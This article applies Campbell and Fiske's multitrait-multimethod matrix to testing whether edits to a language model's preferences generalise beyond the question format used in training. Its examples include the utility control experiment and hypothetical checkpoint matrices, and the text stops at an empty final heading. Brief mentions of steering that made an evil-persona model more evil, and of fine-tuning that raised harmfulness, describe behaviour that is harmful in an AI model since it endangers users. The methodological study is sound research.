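# Multitrait-multimethod tests of changes in language model preferences

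## Why a changed answer may not be a changed preference

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model offered the same two tasks many times will often pick one far more than the other, sometimes when nobody set out to train it that way. Researchers call this a preference, meaning a stable disposition to favour one outcome, task or response over another. The word does not imply that the model has feelings. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses it in much the same way. The paper reports stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of task in 20 models, and takes no position on whether models have experiences.

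Some of these dispositions are unwelcome. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) inferred from a large set of forced choices that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A developer who finds such a preference will want to change it. A preference edit is any fine-tuning, steering or prompting meant to change what a model prefers.

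Researchers who edit a model's preferences often test the result with the same kind of question they used to make the edit. If a model trained on A-or-B questions now gives the desired letters, its preference may have changed, or it may only have learned how to answer A-or-B questions. Psychologists had the same problem with questionnaires, and Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published the multitrait-multimethod matrix in 1959 to address it.

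### Five ways to elicit a preference

A method is one way of eliciting a preference, and it includes the question format, answer format and scoring rule. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model would rather write metaphors or convert temperatures, two of the tasks that Wang and colleagues used. The researcher can ask the same question in five forms.

| Method | What the researcher puts to the model | What counts as favouring metaphors |
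|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | "A: write ten metaphors. B: convert ten temperatures to Celsius. Which would you prefer? Answer A or B." | The share of trials in which the model picks metaphors, over both orders of the options |
| Numeric rating | "From 1 to 7, how much would you like to write ten metaphors?" and, in a separate conversation, the same question about temperatures | The first rating minus the second |
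| Ranking | "Put these six tasks in order, starting with the one you would most like to do," with both tasks on the list | How far metaphors stand above temperatures |
| Free text | "You have some free time. Describe what you would like to work on." | How often a reader, human or model, finds the answer leaning towards that kind of work |
| Costly choice | "Collect as many points as you can. Converting temperatures earns ten points and writing metaphors earns six. Pick one and do it." | How many points the model gives up in order to write metaphors |

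In a costly choice, the model can act on the preference only by giving up something else it is disposed to pursue, here the points. The idea comes from the distinction in economics between stated preferences (what people say they want) and revealed preferences (what their choices show). *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) applied this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model states in the abstract with its decisions in concrete scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that those scenarios were still hypothetical, so the model's decisions had no consequences. In their experiments, the model has to perform the task it picks.

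### Three ways to edit one

In supervised fine-tuning, the researcher pairs prompts with the desired answers and adjusts the model's weights in small steps to make those answers more probable. The answers can take any format. For example, *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) describes fine-tuning on survey ratings, where the correct answer for the value that the edit aims to weaken is 1 out of 6.

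Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one judged better than the other. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and a setting limits how far the model drifts from a frozen copy of the original. The "preference" in the name is that of whoever judged the answers, which the model may or may not come to share.

In activation steering, the researcher leaves the model's weights unchanged but adds a fixed vector to its activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next, as it runs. The vector points in a direction that tracks the preference. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) added such a vector to the activations for one task's text and subtracted it from those for a rival task's text. As the steering strength varied from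 one extreme to the other, the chance that the model chose the first task over its rival rose from about 0.05 to about 0.95. On open-ended prompts, the same vector could have a different effect, appearing to make a model with an evil persona more evil.

### The utility control experiment

Mazeika and colleagues intended utility control to "directly reshape the underlying preference structures" behind a model's behaviour, not just change its outputs.

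Mazeika and colleagues first measured models' preferences. They wrote short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and showed a model two at a time. The prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair ten times in each order to estimate the probability that the model picks one outcome over the other. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which represents each outcome's utility as a bell curve rather than a single point, so that the differences between utilities matched these probabilities as closely as possible. They report that GPT-4o's choices had enough structure for the fitted utilities to predict held-out choices with 92.0% accuracy, compared with 50.3% for a baseline that picks letters at random.

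The researchers took the target for the edit from a simulated citizen assembly. A real citizen assembly brings together a random sample of the public to work out a position on a contentious issue. In the simulation, a large model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, played six citizens for every question. Each had an age, occupation, income and other details from US census data, plus a randomly assigned political party. Each citizen voted for one of the two outcomes, and the share of votes became the target.

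They then fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to match it. If $p$ is the share of citizens who voted for the outcome under A, the loss on a question $q$ is

$$-p\log P_\theta(\text{A}\mid q)-(1-p)\log P_\theta(\text{B}\mid q),$$

where $P_\theta(\text{A}\mid q)$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, answers "A". The loss is lowest when that probability equals $p$. So everything the assembly had to teach reached the model through the odds on a single letter.

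A second term in the loss penalised any change in the model's internal states on a set of general instructions, to protect its other abilities. This was a sensible precaution, but together the two terms favour a model that answers A-or-B preference questions differently and handles ordinary requests as before. Neither term trains the model to apply the new preference in the rest of its behaviour.

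The researchers combined 373 outcomes into 12,746 questions, trained the model on 10,196 of them and kept 2,550 for testing. The model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of the test questions before the edit and 90.6% after it. The test questions used the same A-or-B format as the training questions.

### New items are not new methods

The rise to 90.6% cannot be simply the result of memorised answers, because the model had not trained on those particular pairs. But the data were split by question, and each question pairs two outcomes. With 10,196 training questions and 373 outcomes, each outcome appeared about 55 times in training on average, and Mazeika and colleagues do not mention holding out any outcomes entirely. A model that had learned a rough score for each outcome would do well on new pairs.

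Holding out some outcomes would make the test harder, but the model would still read two options and reply with a letter. A held-out item is a question whose content was not used in the edit. A held-out method is a way of asking that was not used to train the model, tune the settings or select the final version. The two are independent, so a researcher could test old items with a new method by asking the edited model to rate each outcome in the training pairs from 1 to 7. Utility control's main test used new items with the old method, so a good score there is evidence of generalisation across items only.

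The paper has two other results on the edited model, but neither shows whether the change towards the assembly extends beyond forced choices. When Mazeika and colleagues mapped models by their utilities over 150 US policy proposals, the edited model showed visibly less political bias than before, but those utilities also came from forced choices. The other result uses open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, and counts how often the free-text answer is the option with the highest utility for that model. The figure was 36.6% before the edit and 30.0% after it, which the researchers read as mostly preserved. This is a useful check on whether a model's free text matches its own utilities, but it does not measure whether the free text moved towards the assembly. The small drop is also hard to interpret. It could mean that the forced choices changed more than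 the free text did, or just that fine-tuning made the model a little less consistent.

Mazeika and colleagues tested their measurement extensively, but on unedited models. They translated the questions into seven languages, added typos, rephrased them, replaced "A" and "B" with labels like "Red" and "Blue", and placed them inside long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed largely stable. But the model picks one of two labels in every variation, so the tests show only that pairwise choice gives stable results under changes of wording.

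That kind of stability may not extend to other contexts. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models high-utility outcomes as a reward for high-quality work on realistic tasks. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the rewards had no reliable effect. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in choice experiments are not evidence that those preferences affect behaviour elsewhere.

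Mazeika and colleagues present utility control as a simple baseline and a proof of concept. It is a good opening case because the edit clearly worked by its own measure, but that measure does not establish what the edit changed.

### Two explanations of a successful edit

The rise from 73.2% to 90.6% fits two explanations equally well. The model may now favour different outcomes, or it may have learned a way of answering, in which it gives the letter a citizen assembly would give whenever a prompt shows two options and asks for a letter.

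The second explanation matters because models can have habits of answering that don't reflect what they favour. Mazeika and colleagues found one such habit. When GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked "A" whichever option was labelled "A". When the sum was $10,000 or $1,000, its choice depended on the amount, not the letter. They argue convincingly that some models pick the same letter every time to express indifference when the format doesn't let them say so. Averaging over both orders removes the effect of this particular habit from the scores.

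The finding about lives in different countries is harder to interpret. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in pairs of countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, and got a hierarchy much like the one Mazeika and colleagues had found. When they added a midpoint, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair, so all 11 countries received the same score. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the forced choice produced much of the hierarchy. They may be right, but GPT-4o could just as well have learned to give the midpoint answer. A model trained to be inoffensive would probably call all lives equal when given that option, and Mazeika and colleagues had already remarked that the model may deny such a ranking when asked directly. The disagreement between the two formats therefore doesn't show which one measures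 the preference correctly.

This effect appears across models and subjects. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating their preferences, and they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, put the same 48 questions in five equivalent formats. How often a model chose to act changed by up to 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and up to 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) attributed 87.6% of the variance that distinguishes one model's preferences from another's to the particular combination of model, instrument and outcome.

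Fine-tuning can also change how a model answers by accident. *InstructReplay* (2026) describes models trained on factual answers about 30 tokens (word fragments) long, where the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. After training, the models gave terse answers to other prompts too. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, the share of answers that the scoring program could not extract rose from 6% to 45%. Knowledge declined far less when researchers measured it by the likelihood of answer options. So a model's way of answering can change a great deal while what the test is meant to measure changes little. The new way of answering can also appear in formats that were not part of the training, which complicates any test that relies on those formats.

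### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a model choosing between the metaphors and the temperatures picks metaphors in 80% of pairwise choices. A researcher then fine-tunes it on A-or-B questions until it picks temperatures in 90% of them.

If the preference has changed, results from the other four methods should shift in the same direction. The model should rate converting temperatures above writing metaphors, and rank it higher than before. Its free text should favour orderly, mechanical work more often than it did. If the researcher swaps the points, so that metaphors earn ten and temperatures six, the model should sometimes choose temperatures anyway and give up four points. The shifts may differ in size, since the scales differ and some methods are noisier than others.

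If the model has only learned a way of answering, its pairwise choices should shift, while its ratings, free text and choices that require a sacrifice should stay roughly where they would have been without the edit. Rankings are less clear, because putting six tasks in order is close to making a series of pairwise choices, and a habit learned in one could carry over to the other. A shift that appears in the trained method and similar methods, but not in dissimilar ones, is a format-bound change.

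A habit of answering with certain letters is a stable disposition, so it counts as a preference under the definition above, but a very narrow one that covers only replies to one sort of question. Developers who edit a model usually want to change more than that. If the model values lives equally in a quiz but unequally when it helps to dispatch ambulances, the edit has not achieved what they wanted.

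Some changes show up in several methods without being the preference change the researcher intended. A model might learn to favour the duller task in anything that looks like a questionnaire. That habit would change its ratings, rankings and pairwise choices, and perhaps its free text, but not its choices when points were at stake. Or the edit might be too broad and make the model keener on any mechanical or repetitive work. All five methods would then agree, even though the edit had changed more than the researcher intended. To catch this, the researcher also has to measure at least one preference that the edit was not meant to affect, such as between explaining a concept and recommending a product, and check whether it has changed.

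## The multitrait-multimethod matrix

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed that psychologists measure at least two traits by at least two methods and look at all the correlations together. Campbell and Fiske were interested in how people differ, so their traits were things like assertiveness and honesty. When the subjects are language models, each trait is a preference.

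### Why one method is not enough

Campbell and Fiske treated every test as a "trait-method unit". Part of the test, such as a question about honesty, represents the trait. The rest is procedure, such as a seven-point scale or an interview, which could also measure quite different traits. People respond to both parts, so both contribute to the variation in their scores. Method variance is the variation that comes from how a question is asked and scored.

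In 1920, Edward Thorndike found that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated .63 with ratings of their voice quality. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two scores have no linear relationship.) He blamed a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of someone influences every rating. But he had only common sense as grounds for thinking that .63 was too high. When two scores come from the same method, a high correlation can mean that the traits really are related or that the method has pushed both scores the same way, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

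A study of attitudes to authority shows how misleading this can be. In interviews with 57 people, attitude towards one's father correlated .64 with attitude towards one's boss. The same people had also described their fathers and bosses on a checklist of traits, and attitude to the boss in the interview correlated −.10 with attitude to the boss on the checklist. The two methods weren't measuring the same thing, so the .64 correlation was very little evidence of a general attitude to authority.

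Repeating the interview would not have exposed the problem, because the procedure affects the second set of scores in the same way as the first. Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and validity on one continuum. Both are agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait, using methods that are as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. The held-out A-or-B questions in the utility control experiment are close to the reliability end.

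Psychologists rarely have a perfect measure of what they study, so they usually can't compare a test with the truth. Thompson (2026) recounts in *William Wimsatt, Donald Campbell, and the Idea of Robustness* that Campbell thought researchers could only check one flawed measure against other flawed measures. Agreement between the measures is still some evidence that they are right if their flaws are different, because unrelated errors are unlikely to produce the same result.

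### Why agreement is not enough either

A test can also fail by correlating too highly with tests of something else. The standard example in 1959 was the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. R. L. Thorndike had compared parts of it with parts of a test of mental alertness, and Campbell and Fiske arranged six of his measures as two traits, each measured by three kinds of task: memory, comprehension and vocabulary. The three social intelligence scores had low correlations with one another (.30, .23 and .31). Their correlations with mental alertness scores from different kinds of task were between .29 and .40. The average correlation was slightly higher between the two traits (.33) than among the social intelligence scores (.28), so there was no reason to interpret what those three scores had in common as social intelligence.

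Campbell and Fiske therefore asked for two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity means that different methods meant to measure the same trait agree. Discriminant validity means that measures meant to capture different traits can be told apart. For example, an edit that made a model keener on all repetitive work could show convergent validity but not discriminant validity.

Discrimination is harder to establish than convergence. Two clearly distinct methods are enough to show convergence, but a researcher can only show that a trait differs from the other traits in the study. The choice of those traits also matters. Campbell and Fiske remark that social poise would probably be easy to separate from aesthetic interests, and that comparing it with leadership is more useful.

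### A matrix for 40 checkpoints

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes one model in 40 different ways and saves each result as a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights. The researcher scores every checkpoint on its preference for writing metaphors over converting temperatures and its preference for explaining a concept over recommending a product. Each preference gets one score from pairwise choices and another from numeric ratings. The checkpoints take the place of human subjects, as 25 language models do in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), which applies a matrix to personality inventories.

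Each entry below is a correlation across the 40 checkpoints. The numbers are hypothetical.

| | Metaphors, choice | Explaining, choice | Metaphors, rating | Explaining, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Metaphors, choice** | (.90) | | | |
| **Explaining, choice** | .45 | (.90) | | |
| **Metaphors, rating** | .60 | .15 | (.80) | |
| **Explaining, rating** | .15 | .60 | .45 | (.80) |

The matrix has four kinds of entry, to which Campbell and Fiske gave rather heavy names:

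- The reliabilities, in brackets, are monotrait-monomethod values. They show how well a method reproduces its own results when the researcher runs it again.
- The two correlations of .60 are monotrait-heteromethod values: same preference, different methods. Together they make up the validity diagonal.
- The two correlations of .45 are heterotrait-monomethod values: different preferences, same method.
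- The two correlations of .15 are heterotrait-heteromethod values. These pairs of scores share neither a preference nor a method, so they serve as a baseline.

Campbell and Fiske set four criteria. The first concerns convergent validity and the other three discriminant validity.

| Criterion | In this matrix | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Values in the validity diagonal differ significantly from zero and are large enough to be worth pursuing. | .60 and .60 | Met |
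| 2. Each validity value is higher than the values in its row and column that share neither trait nor method. | .60 against .15 | Met |
| 3. Each measure correlates more highly with a different method's measure of the same trait than with its own method's measures of other traits. | .60 against .45 | Met, but not securely |
| 4. The traits show the same pattern of correlations with one another within each method and between methods. | One pair of traits | Not testable |

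Forty checkpoints is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .60 runs from about .35 to .77, so the first criterion is still met, and so is the second, because .15 is far below .60. The gap between .60 and .45 could be due to chance. Even if the two underlying correlations were equal, a gap at least that large would appear in more than a third of samples of this size, so the researcher can't yet conclude that a checkpoint's score depends more on what it prefers than on how the question was asked.

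The fourth criterion needs at least three traits, since two traits have only one correlation between them and one number has no pattern. Campbell and Fiske could test it properly on ratings of 124 first-year clinical psychology students, because the study covered 22 traits and therefore 231 pairs. They listed the 231 correlations from the students' self-ratings, did the same for the ratings by their teammates, and found that the two lists correlated at .84. So the students and their teammates had very similar ideas about which traits go together, even though they often disagreed about how much of a trait a particular student had.

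Most of the tests that Campbell and Fiske examined failed the second criterion, the third, or both, though neither sounds demanding. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, for example, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated between .63 and .78 with one another, but only .10 to .16 with a word-association test of the same four traits. The data on clinical psychology students gave some of the best results, with validity values for assertiveness of .71, .48 and .46 across three pairs of raters. Even there, students' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated slightly more with teammates' ratings of their talkativeness (.48) than with teammates' ratings of their assertiveness (.46).

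### What method variance looks like

Campbell and Fiske estimated method variance by comparing the correlation between two traits measured by the same method with their correlation when measured by different methods. In the matrix of checkpoints, these correlations are .45 and .15, so asking about both preferences in the same way adds .30 to the correlation between them.

One possible reason is that some checkpoints answer more decisively than others. Suppose most of the 40 favour metaphors and most favour explaining, but some pick their favourite 95% of the time and others 65%. The decisive checkpoints would score higher on both preferences in pairwise choice, even if they didn't like either task more than the others did. Ratings could have a similar problem if some checkpoints use the whole scale and others stay near the middle.

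Whether decisiveness is a nuisance depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Campbell and Fiske point out that a habit of agreeing with every statement is an unwanted response set for one tester and the trait of interest for another. A researcher who wanted to know how fine-tuning affects decisiveness would treat it as the trait and the two preferences as methods of measuring it.

The .15 is harder to interpret. It could mean that checkpoints which like metaphors also tend to like explaining things, or that pairwise choice and rating share some method variance, since both ask the model a short written question about tasks and call for a short answer. Campbell and Fiske discuss a similar case, in which people answered verbal and pictorial questions about mechanical and electrical facts. One analyst had attributed 61% of the systematic variance to a general factor. This factor might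 have been technical competence, but every question was multiple choice, so it might also have been skill at taking multiple-choice tests. Campbell and Fiske thought that deciding between the two would require more distinct methods and more independent traits.

If the validity values had been near zero, there would have been three possible explanations: both methods might measure the preference poorly, one of them might measure something else, or there might be no single preference, only separate tendencies each tied to one kind of question. Campbell and Fiske saw this last possibility as a reason to rethink the trait, not necessarily to discard the test.

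### Correcting for unreliability

Random error lowers correlations. If a checkpoint's rating score moves up and down from run to run, it can't correlate perfectly with anything, even when the rating and the pairwise choice measure exactly the same preference. The standard correction estimates what the correlation would be if both methods were free of random error:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}=\frac{.60}{\sqrt{.90\times .80}}\approx .71$$

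Here $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation between the two methods, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are their reliabilities. The corrected correlation estimates how closely the two methods would agree about the checkpoints without random measurement error. It is well below 1, so random error does not explain all of the disagreement between the methods. The correction also widens the confidence interval to about .42 to .91, and this interval ignores any uncertainty in the reliabilities.

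The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. This is reasonable for a choice and a rating from separate conversations, but less so for two preferences scored by the same method in the same run. For instance, if the researcher draws a new wording for each run, a wording that leads a checkpoint to spread out its ratings would exaggerate both preferences. Campbell and Fiske expected errors to be correlated within a method for this sort of reason.

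It would therefore be a mistake to correct the .45s in the same way. The difference between a checkpoint's two preferences can be measured by choice or by rating. If we correct every correlation in the matrix as though the errors were independent, these two measures of the difference correlate 1.13, which is impossible, so some of the error must be common to both preferences within a method.

### Trait factors and method factors

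Campbell and Fiske judged a matrix by inspecting it, and thought summary statistics would be premature. Later psychologists wanted to estimate how much of each score came from the trait and how much from the method, much as generalisability theory divides variance among several sources. Most of them used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher proposes unobserved variables, called factors, and estimates how strongly each would have to influence the scores to reproduce the observed correlations.

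The most obvious model gives every trait and every method a factor of its own. It is called the correlated trait-correlated method model, or CT-CM:

$$Y_{ik}=\lambda_{ik}T_i+\gamma_{ik}M_k+E_{ik}$$

A checkpoint's score $Y_{ik}$ on preference $i$ by method $k$ is a weighted sum of a trait factor $T_i$ and a method factor $M_k$, plus random error $E_{ik}$. The weights are the loadings $\lambda_{ik}$ and $\gamma_{ik}$. Traits may correlate with each other, as may methods, but the model assumes that traits are uncorrelated with methods. It also assumes that each method has only one kind of effect, which may be stronger for some traits than for others. These assumptions would mean, for example, that decisive checkpoints are no more likely than others to favour metaphors, and that decisiveness is the only thing pairwise choice adds to the scores.

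The model is attractive because it splits each score's variance into trait, method and error. The trouble is that different splits can fit the data equally well. To see this in the matrix above, let the loadings be the same for every score, and let $t$ and $m$ be the shares of variance due to trait and method. If $\phi$ is the correlation between the two traits and $\rho$ the correlation between the two methods, then

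$$t+m\rho=.60,\qquad t\phi+m=.45,\qquad t\phi+m\rho=.15.$$

With three equations and four unknowns, more than one solution reproduces every correlation exactly. In one, the methods are unrelated ($\rho=0$) and the preferences correlate .25, so the trait accounts for 60% of the variance and the method for 30%. In another, the preferences are unrelated ($\phi=0$) and the methods correlate .33, so trait and method account for 45% each. The earlier puzzle about the .15 therefore affects the answer to the main question, which is how much of a score reflects the preference.

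Adding traits and methods would give more equations, but these might still have no unique solution. Eid (2000), in *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions*, notes that the CT-CM model has no unique solution when all the loadings on each factor are equal, whatever the size of the matrix.

### When the estimates fail

Unequal loadings can make a unique solution possible in principle, but the software often fails to converge or returns an impossible estimate, such as a negative variance or a correlation above 1. In *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, Marsh and Bailey (1991) fitted the CT-CM model to 255 matrices from a survey of American schoolboys and 180 matrices of simulated data. They got a proper solution for only 24% of the real matrices and 22% of the simulated ones. For small matrices with small samples, the model failed every time on the real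 data and 90% of the time on the simulated data. Their smallest samples had 125 and 160 subjects, so 40 checkpoints would probably be too few.

They had much more success with the correlated uniqueness model, which gave proper solutions for 99% and 96% of the matrices. This model keeps the trait factors but drops the method factors. Instead, it lets the parts of the scores that the traits don't explain correlate within each method, so a method can have several kinds of effect at once. But it assumes that the effects of one method are unrelated to those of any other, which is hard to believe for methods as alike as pairwise choice and ranking. In the matrix of checkpoints, this assumption forces the solution in which the trait accounts for 60% of the variance, an estimate that would be too high if choices and ratings do share some method variance. The model also mixes method effects with random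 error, so, as Eid points out, it can make the scores look less reliable than they are.

A model that converges and fits well may still be wrong. In *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*, Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart (2015) simulated data from two known structures, each with one trait and three methods, and fitted four models to them. The model with correlated method factors, the single-trait version of CT-CM, failed to converge about 35% of the time. When it did converge, it fit well by the usual measures even though it matched neither structure, because it has so many adjustable parameters that it can fit almost any data.

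### Taking one method as the reference

Eid proposed a model with one method factor fewer than there are methods. Its name is CT-C(M−1), for correlated traits and correlated methods minus one. The researcher picks a reference method, and the model defines the trait as whatever that method measures, apart from random error. Every other method is then compared with it:

$$T_{il}=\mu_{il}+\lambda_{il}T_{ik}+M_{il}$$

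Here $T_{ik}$ is the error-free score on trait $i$ by the reference method $k$, and $T_{il}$ is the error-free score on the same trait by another method $l$. The equation is an ordinary regression with intercept $\mu_{il}$, slope $\lambda_{il}$ and residual $M_{il}$, which is the part of $T_{il}$ not predicted by $T_{ik}$. The residual is uncorrelated with the reference score by construction, whereas the CT-CM model requires an assumption that traits and methods are unrelated. Eid adds one substantial assumption about method effects, that a method's residuals for different traits are all proportional to one another. If ratings overstate one preference relative to choices, they must misstate the others in fixed proportion to that error.

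The share of error-free variance that the reference method predicts is called the consistency coefficient. For two scores, it is the square of the corrected correlation. If pairwise choice is the reference in the matrix of checkpoints, the coefficient for ratings is $.60^2/(.90\times.80)=.50$. Of the total variance in the rating scores, 40% is predictable from pairwise choices, 40% is specific to ratings and 20% is random error. (The full model would need extra restrictions here, since two traits and two methods are too few to estimate it freely.)

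These figures depend on which method is the reference. Eid reanalysed ratings of 80 managers made by the managers themselves, their supervisors and their subordinates, and the fit of the model changed with the choice of reference method. Geiser and colleagues recommend using the method with the strongest theoretical justification as a measure of the trait or, if there is none, the method least like the others.

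The trained method would be a bad choice for preference edits, because the trait would then be whatever A-or-B questions measure, including any tendency the edit had created to answer with certain letters. If the ratings did not also change, this would appear in the statistical model as an effect specific to ratings.

A reference method isn't always appropriate. Geiser and colleagues distinguish structurally different methods, such as a self-report and a parent's report, from interchangeable ones, such as ratings of the same professor by randomly chosen students. Ten paraphrases of one rating question would be close to interchangeable. There is no reason to choose one as the reference, so a symmetrical model with equal loadings makes more sense, and each paraphrase's effect can be treated as a random departure from a common score. A rating and a choice that requires giving something up are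 structurally different, so the reference model fits that design better.

Psychologists have not agreed on a single model. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, describe CT-CM as a conceptual gold standard but not an empirical one, because it often fails even on data simulated to suit it. They return to the 1959 criteria, but measure each combination of trait and method with several questions, use a factor model to remove random error from the correlations, and test statistically whether the validity values exceed the others. They tried this on survey and test data from 18,047 people.

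Researchers can easily ask several questions for each combination, since language models can answer thousands of prompts in an afternoon. Checkpoints are scarcer because each needs its own fine-tuning run. With only 40 checkpoints, a researcher is probably better off applying the original criteria, with confidence intervals and a correction for unreliability, than trying to estimate a full set of trait and method factors.

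## Turning the matrix into a test of change

Campbell and Fiske's matrix is made up of correlations across subjects, so it needs many subjects. A developer who edits a preference usually has one model. Measuring that model by five methods before and after the edit gives ten scores for each preference, but they all come from one subject, so the correlations can't be calculated.

More subjects would only partly solve the problem, because correlations don't depend on averages. If an edit raised every method's score for the preference for converting temperatures by the same amount in all 40 checkpoints, no correlation in the matrix would change. A test of change therefore has to compare average scores.

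### Items, seeds, checkpoints and models

The researcher still has to average over something, and that choice limits what the result can support.

Averaging over items takes the fewest resources. The researcher compares one edited model with its control checkpoint, a copy trained in the same way on the same prompts but with its original answers kept. They might use 50 pairs of tasks, each with one literary task and one mechanical one. If the shift holds across the pairs, this set of weights now favours mechanical tasks in general, not just the few in the test. The pairs probably won't all shift equally. Trials of antidepressants have the same difficulty, since a drug can relieve some symptoms on a questionnaire more than others. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) found in simulations that ignoring such differences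 can make standard errors up to 50% too small.

To learn whether a training recipe would work again, a researcher has to repeat the training with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random parts of a run, such as the order of the examples. Items from one checkpoint can't show this. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared sets of five fine-tunes that differed only in their seed. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, but in the most extreme case the harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Few researchers make this comparison, because fine-tuning large models is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out. A developer about to release one checkpoint can perhaps do without it, but someone who recommends a way of editing preferences needs it.

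With many different edits, such as the 40 checkpoints, the researcher can correlate shifts instead of scores to test whether the edits that change pairwise choices most also change ratings most. A high correlation means that ratings and choices respond to the same edits, which is evidence about the methods but weaker evidence about any single edit. It can also mislead if the edits differ mainly in training length, because longer training may change everything.

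Finally, the subjects can be different models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts Campbell and Fiske's criteria to 56 benchmarks by checking whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models in a similar order. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* also correlates scores across models. With only 25 models, a correlation of .50 would have a 95% confidence interval of about .13 to .75. The bigger limitation is that models differ for many reasons, including their size and training data. Two methods could rank models similarly by how much they like metaphors, but the methods' scores could still change differently when a developer fine-tunes one of those models on A-or-B questions.

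### A matrix of shifts

For a single edit, the researcher can put the shifts in a table with a row for each preference and a column for each method. A shift is the edited model's score minus the control checkpoint's score. Raw shifts come in different units, such as percentage points for choices and scale points for ratings, so the researcher divides each one by the standard deviation of that method's scores across a fixed set of task pairs at the control checkpoint. The researcher should choose this divisor before seeing any results because it affects every comparison between methods.

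Each shift also needs a sign. A shift in the target preference is positive if it goes the way the edit intended, and a shift in an untouched preference is positive if it strengthens the leaning the control checkpoint already had. Convergent validity now means that the target preference also shifts in the held-out methods, and discriminant validity means that the untouched preferences do not shift.

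The shift for trait $t$ and method $m$ can have four sources:

$$\Delta_{tm}=\lambda_m\delta_t+\beta_m+\kappa_{tm}+\varepsilon_{tm}$$

- $\lambda_m\delta_t$ is the change in the preference itself, $\delta_t$, multiplied by the method's sensitivity, $\lambda_m$.
- $\beta_m$ is a general response shift, a change in how the model answers this kind of question whatever the preference.
- $\kappa_{tm}$ is a format-bound change, which affects one preference in one method.
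- $\varepsilon_{tm}$ is noise from training and sampling.

This is a working formalisation, not an established model. It adapts the linear model that splits a score into trait, method and error. The method factor in that linear model varies between subjects, as *Evaluating the quality of survey and administrative data with generalized multitrait-multimethod models* (2015) explains. Here the only subject is a single edited language model, so $\beta_m$ is one number for each method.

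To see what a before-and-after comparison removes, write out the two scores behind a shift:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{control:}\quad & \alpha_{tm}+\lambda_m T_t+\text{noise}\\
\text{edited:}\quad & \alpha_{tm}+\lambda_m(T_t+\delta_t)+\beta_m+\kappa_{tm}+\text{noise}
\end{aligned}$$

Here $T_t$ is the strength of the preference before the edit, and $\alpha_{tm}$ is any stable tendency of the method to overstate or understate it. For example, the model may always seem to like metaphors more in free text than in pairwise choices, because open-ended prompts tend to produce literary writing. The edited model and the control checkpoint share that tendency, so subtracting one score from the other cancels $\alpha_{tm}$. Two methods can therefore give similar estimates of how much the edit changed the model's preference for metaphors, even if they give different estimates of how strong that preference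 is.

Methods can still differ in how sensitive they are to the same change in preference. If pairwise choice has a sensitivity of 1.0 and costly choice has a sensitivity of 0.5, a real change of 1.0 produces shifts of 1.0 and 0.5, respectively. A smaller shift in a held-out method therefore does not by itself show that the edit was format-bound.

All this assumes that the edit does not change any method's sensitivity. In *A longitudinal multilevel CFA-MTMM model for interchangeable and structurally different methods*, Koch, Schultze and colleagues (2014) recommend that psychologists check that both the sensitivities and the intercepts (the $\alpha$ terms) are unchanged before interpreting a change in averages. If an edit changes a method's sensitivity from $\lambda_m$ to $\lambda'_m$, the shift gains an extra term, $(\lambda'_m-\lambda_m)(T_t+\delta_t)$, which can be large even when $\delta_t$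 is zero. The extra term looks like a general response shift if the preferences are about equally strong, and like a format-bound change if one is much stronger than the others.

A researcher can't solve the equation from the shifts alone, because five methods and four preferences give only 20 shifts for 34 unknowns, before counting noise. Earlier experiments may give rough values for the sensitivities, and the untouched preferences give an estimate of $\beta_m$. If the untouched preferences shift in only one method, the likely reason is a response shift, whereas a shift in every method probably means the edit was too broad.

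### What psychologists found when they measured change

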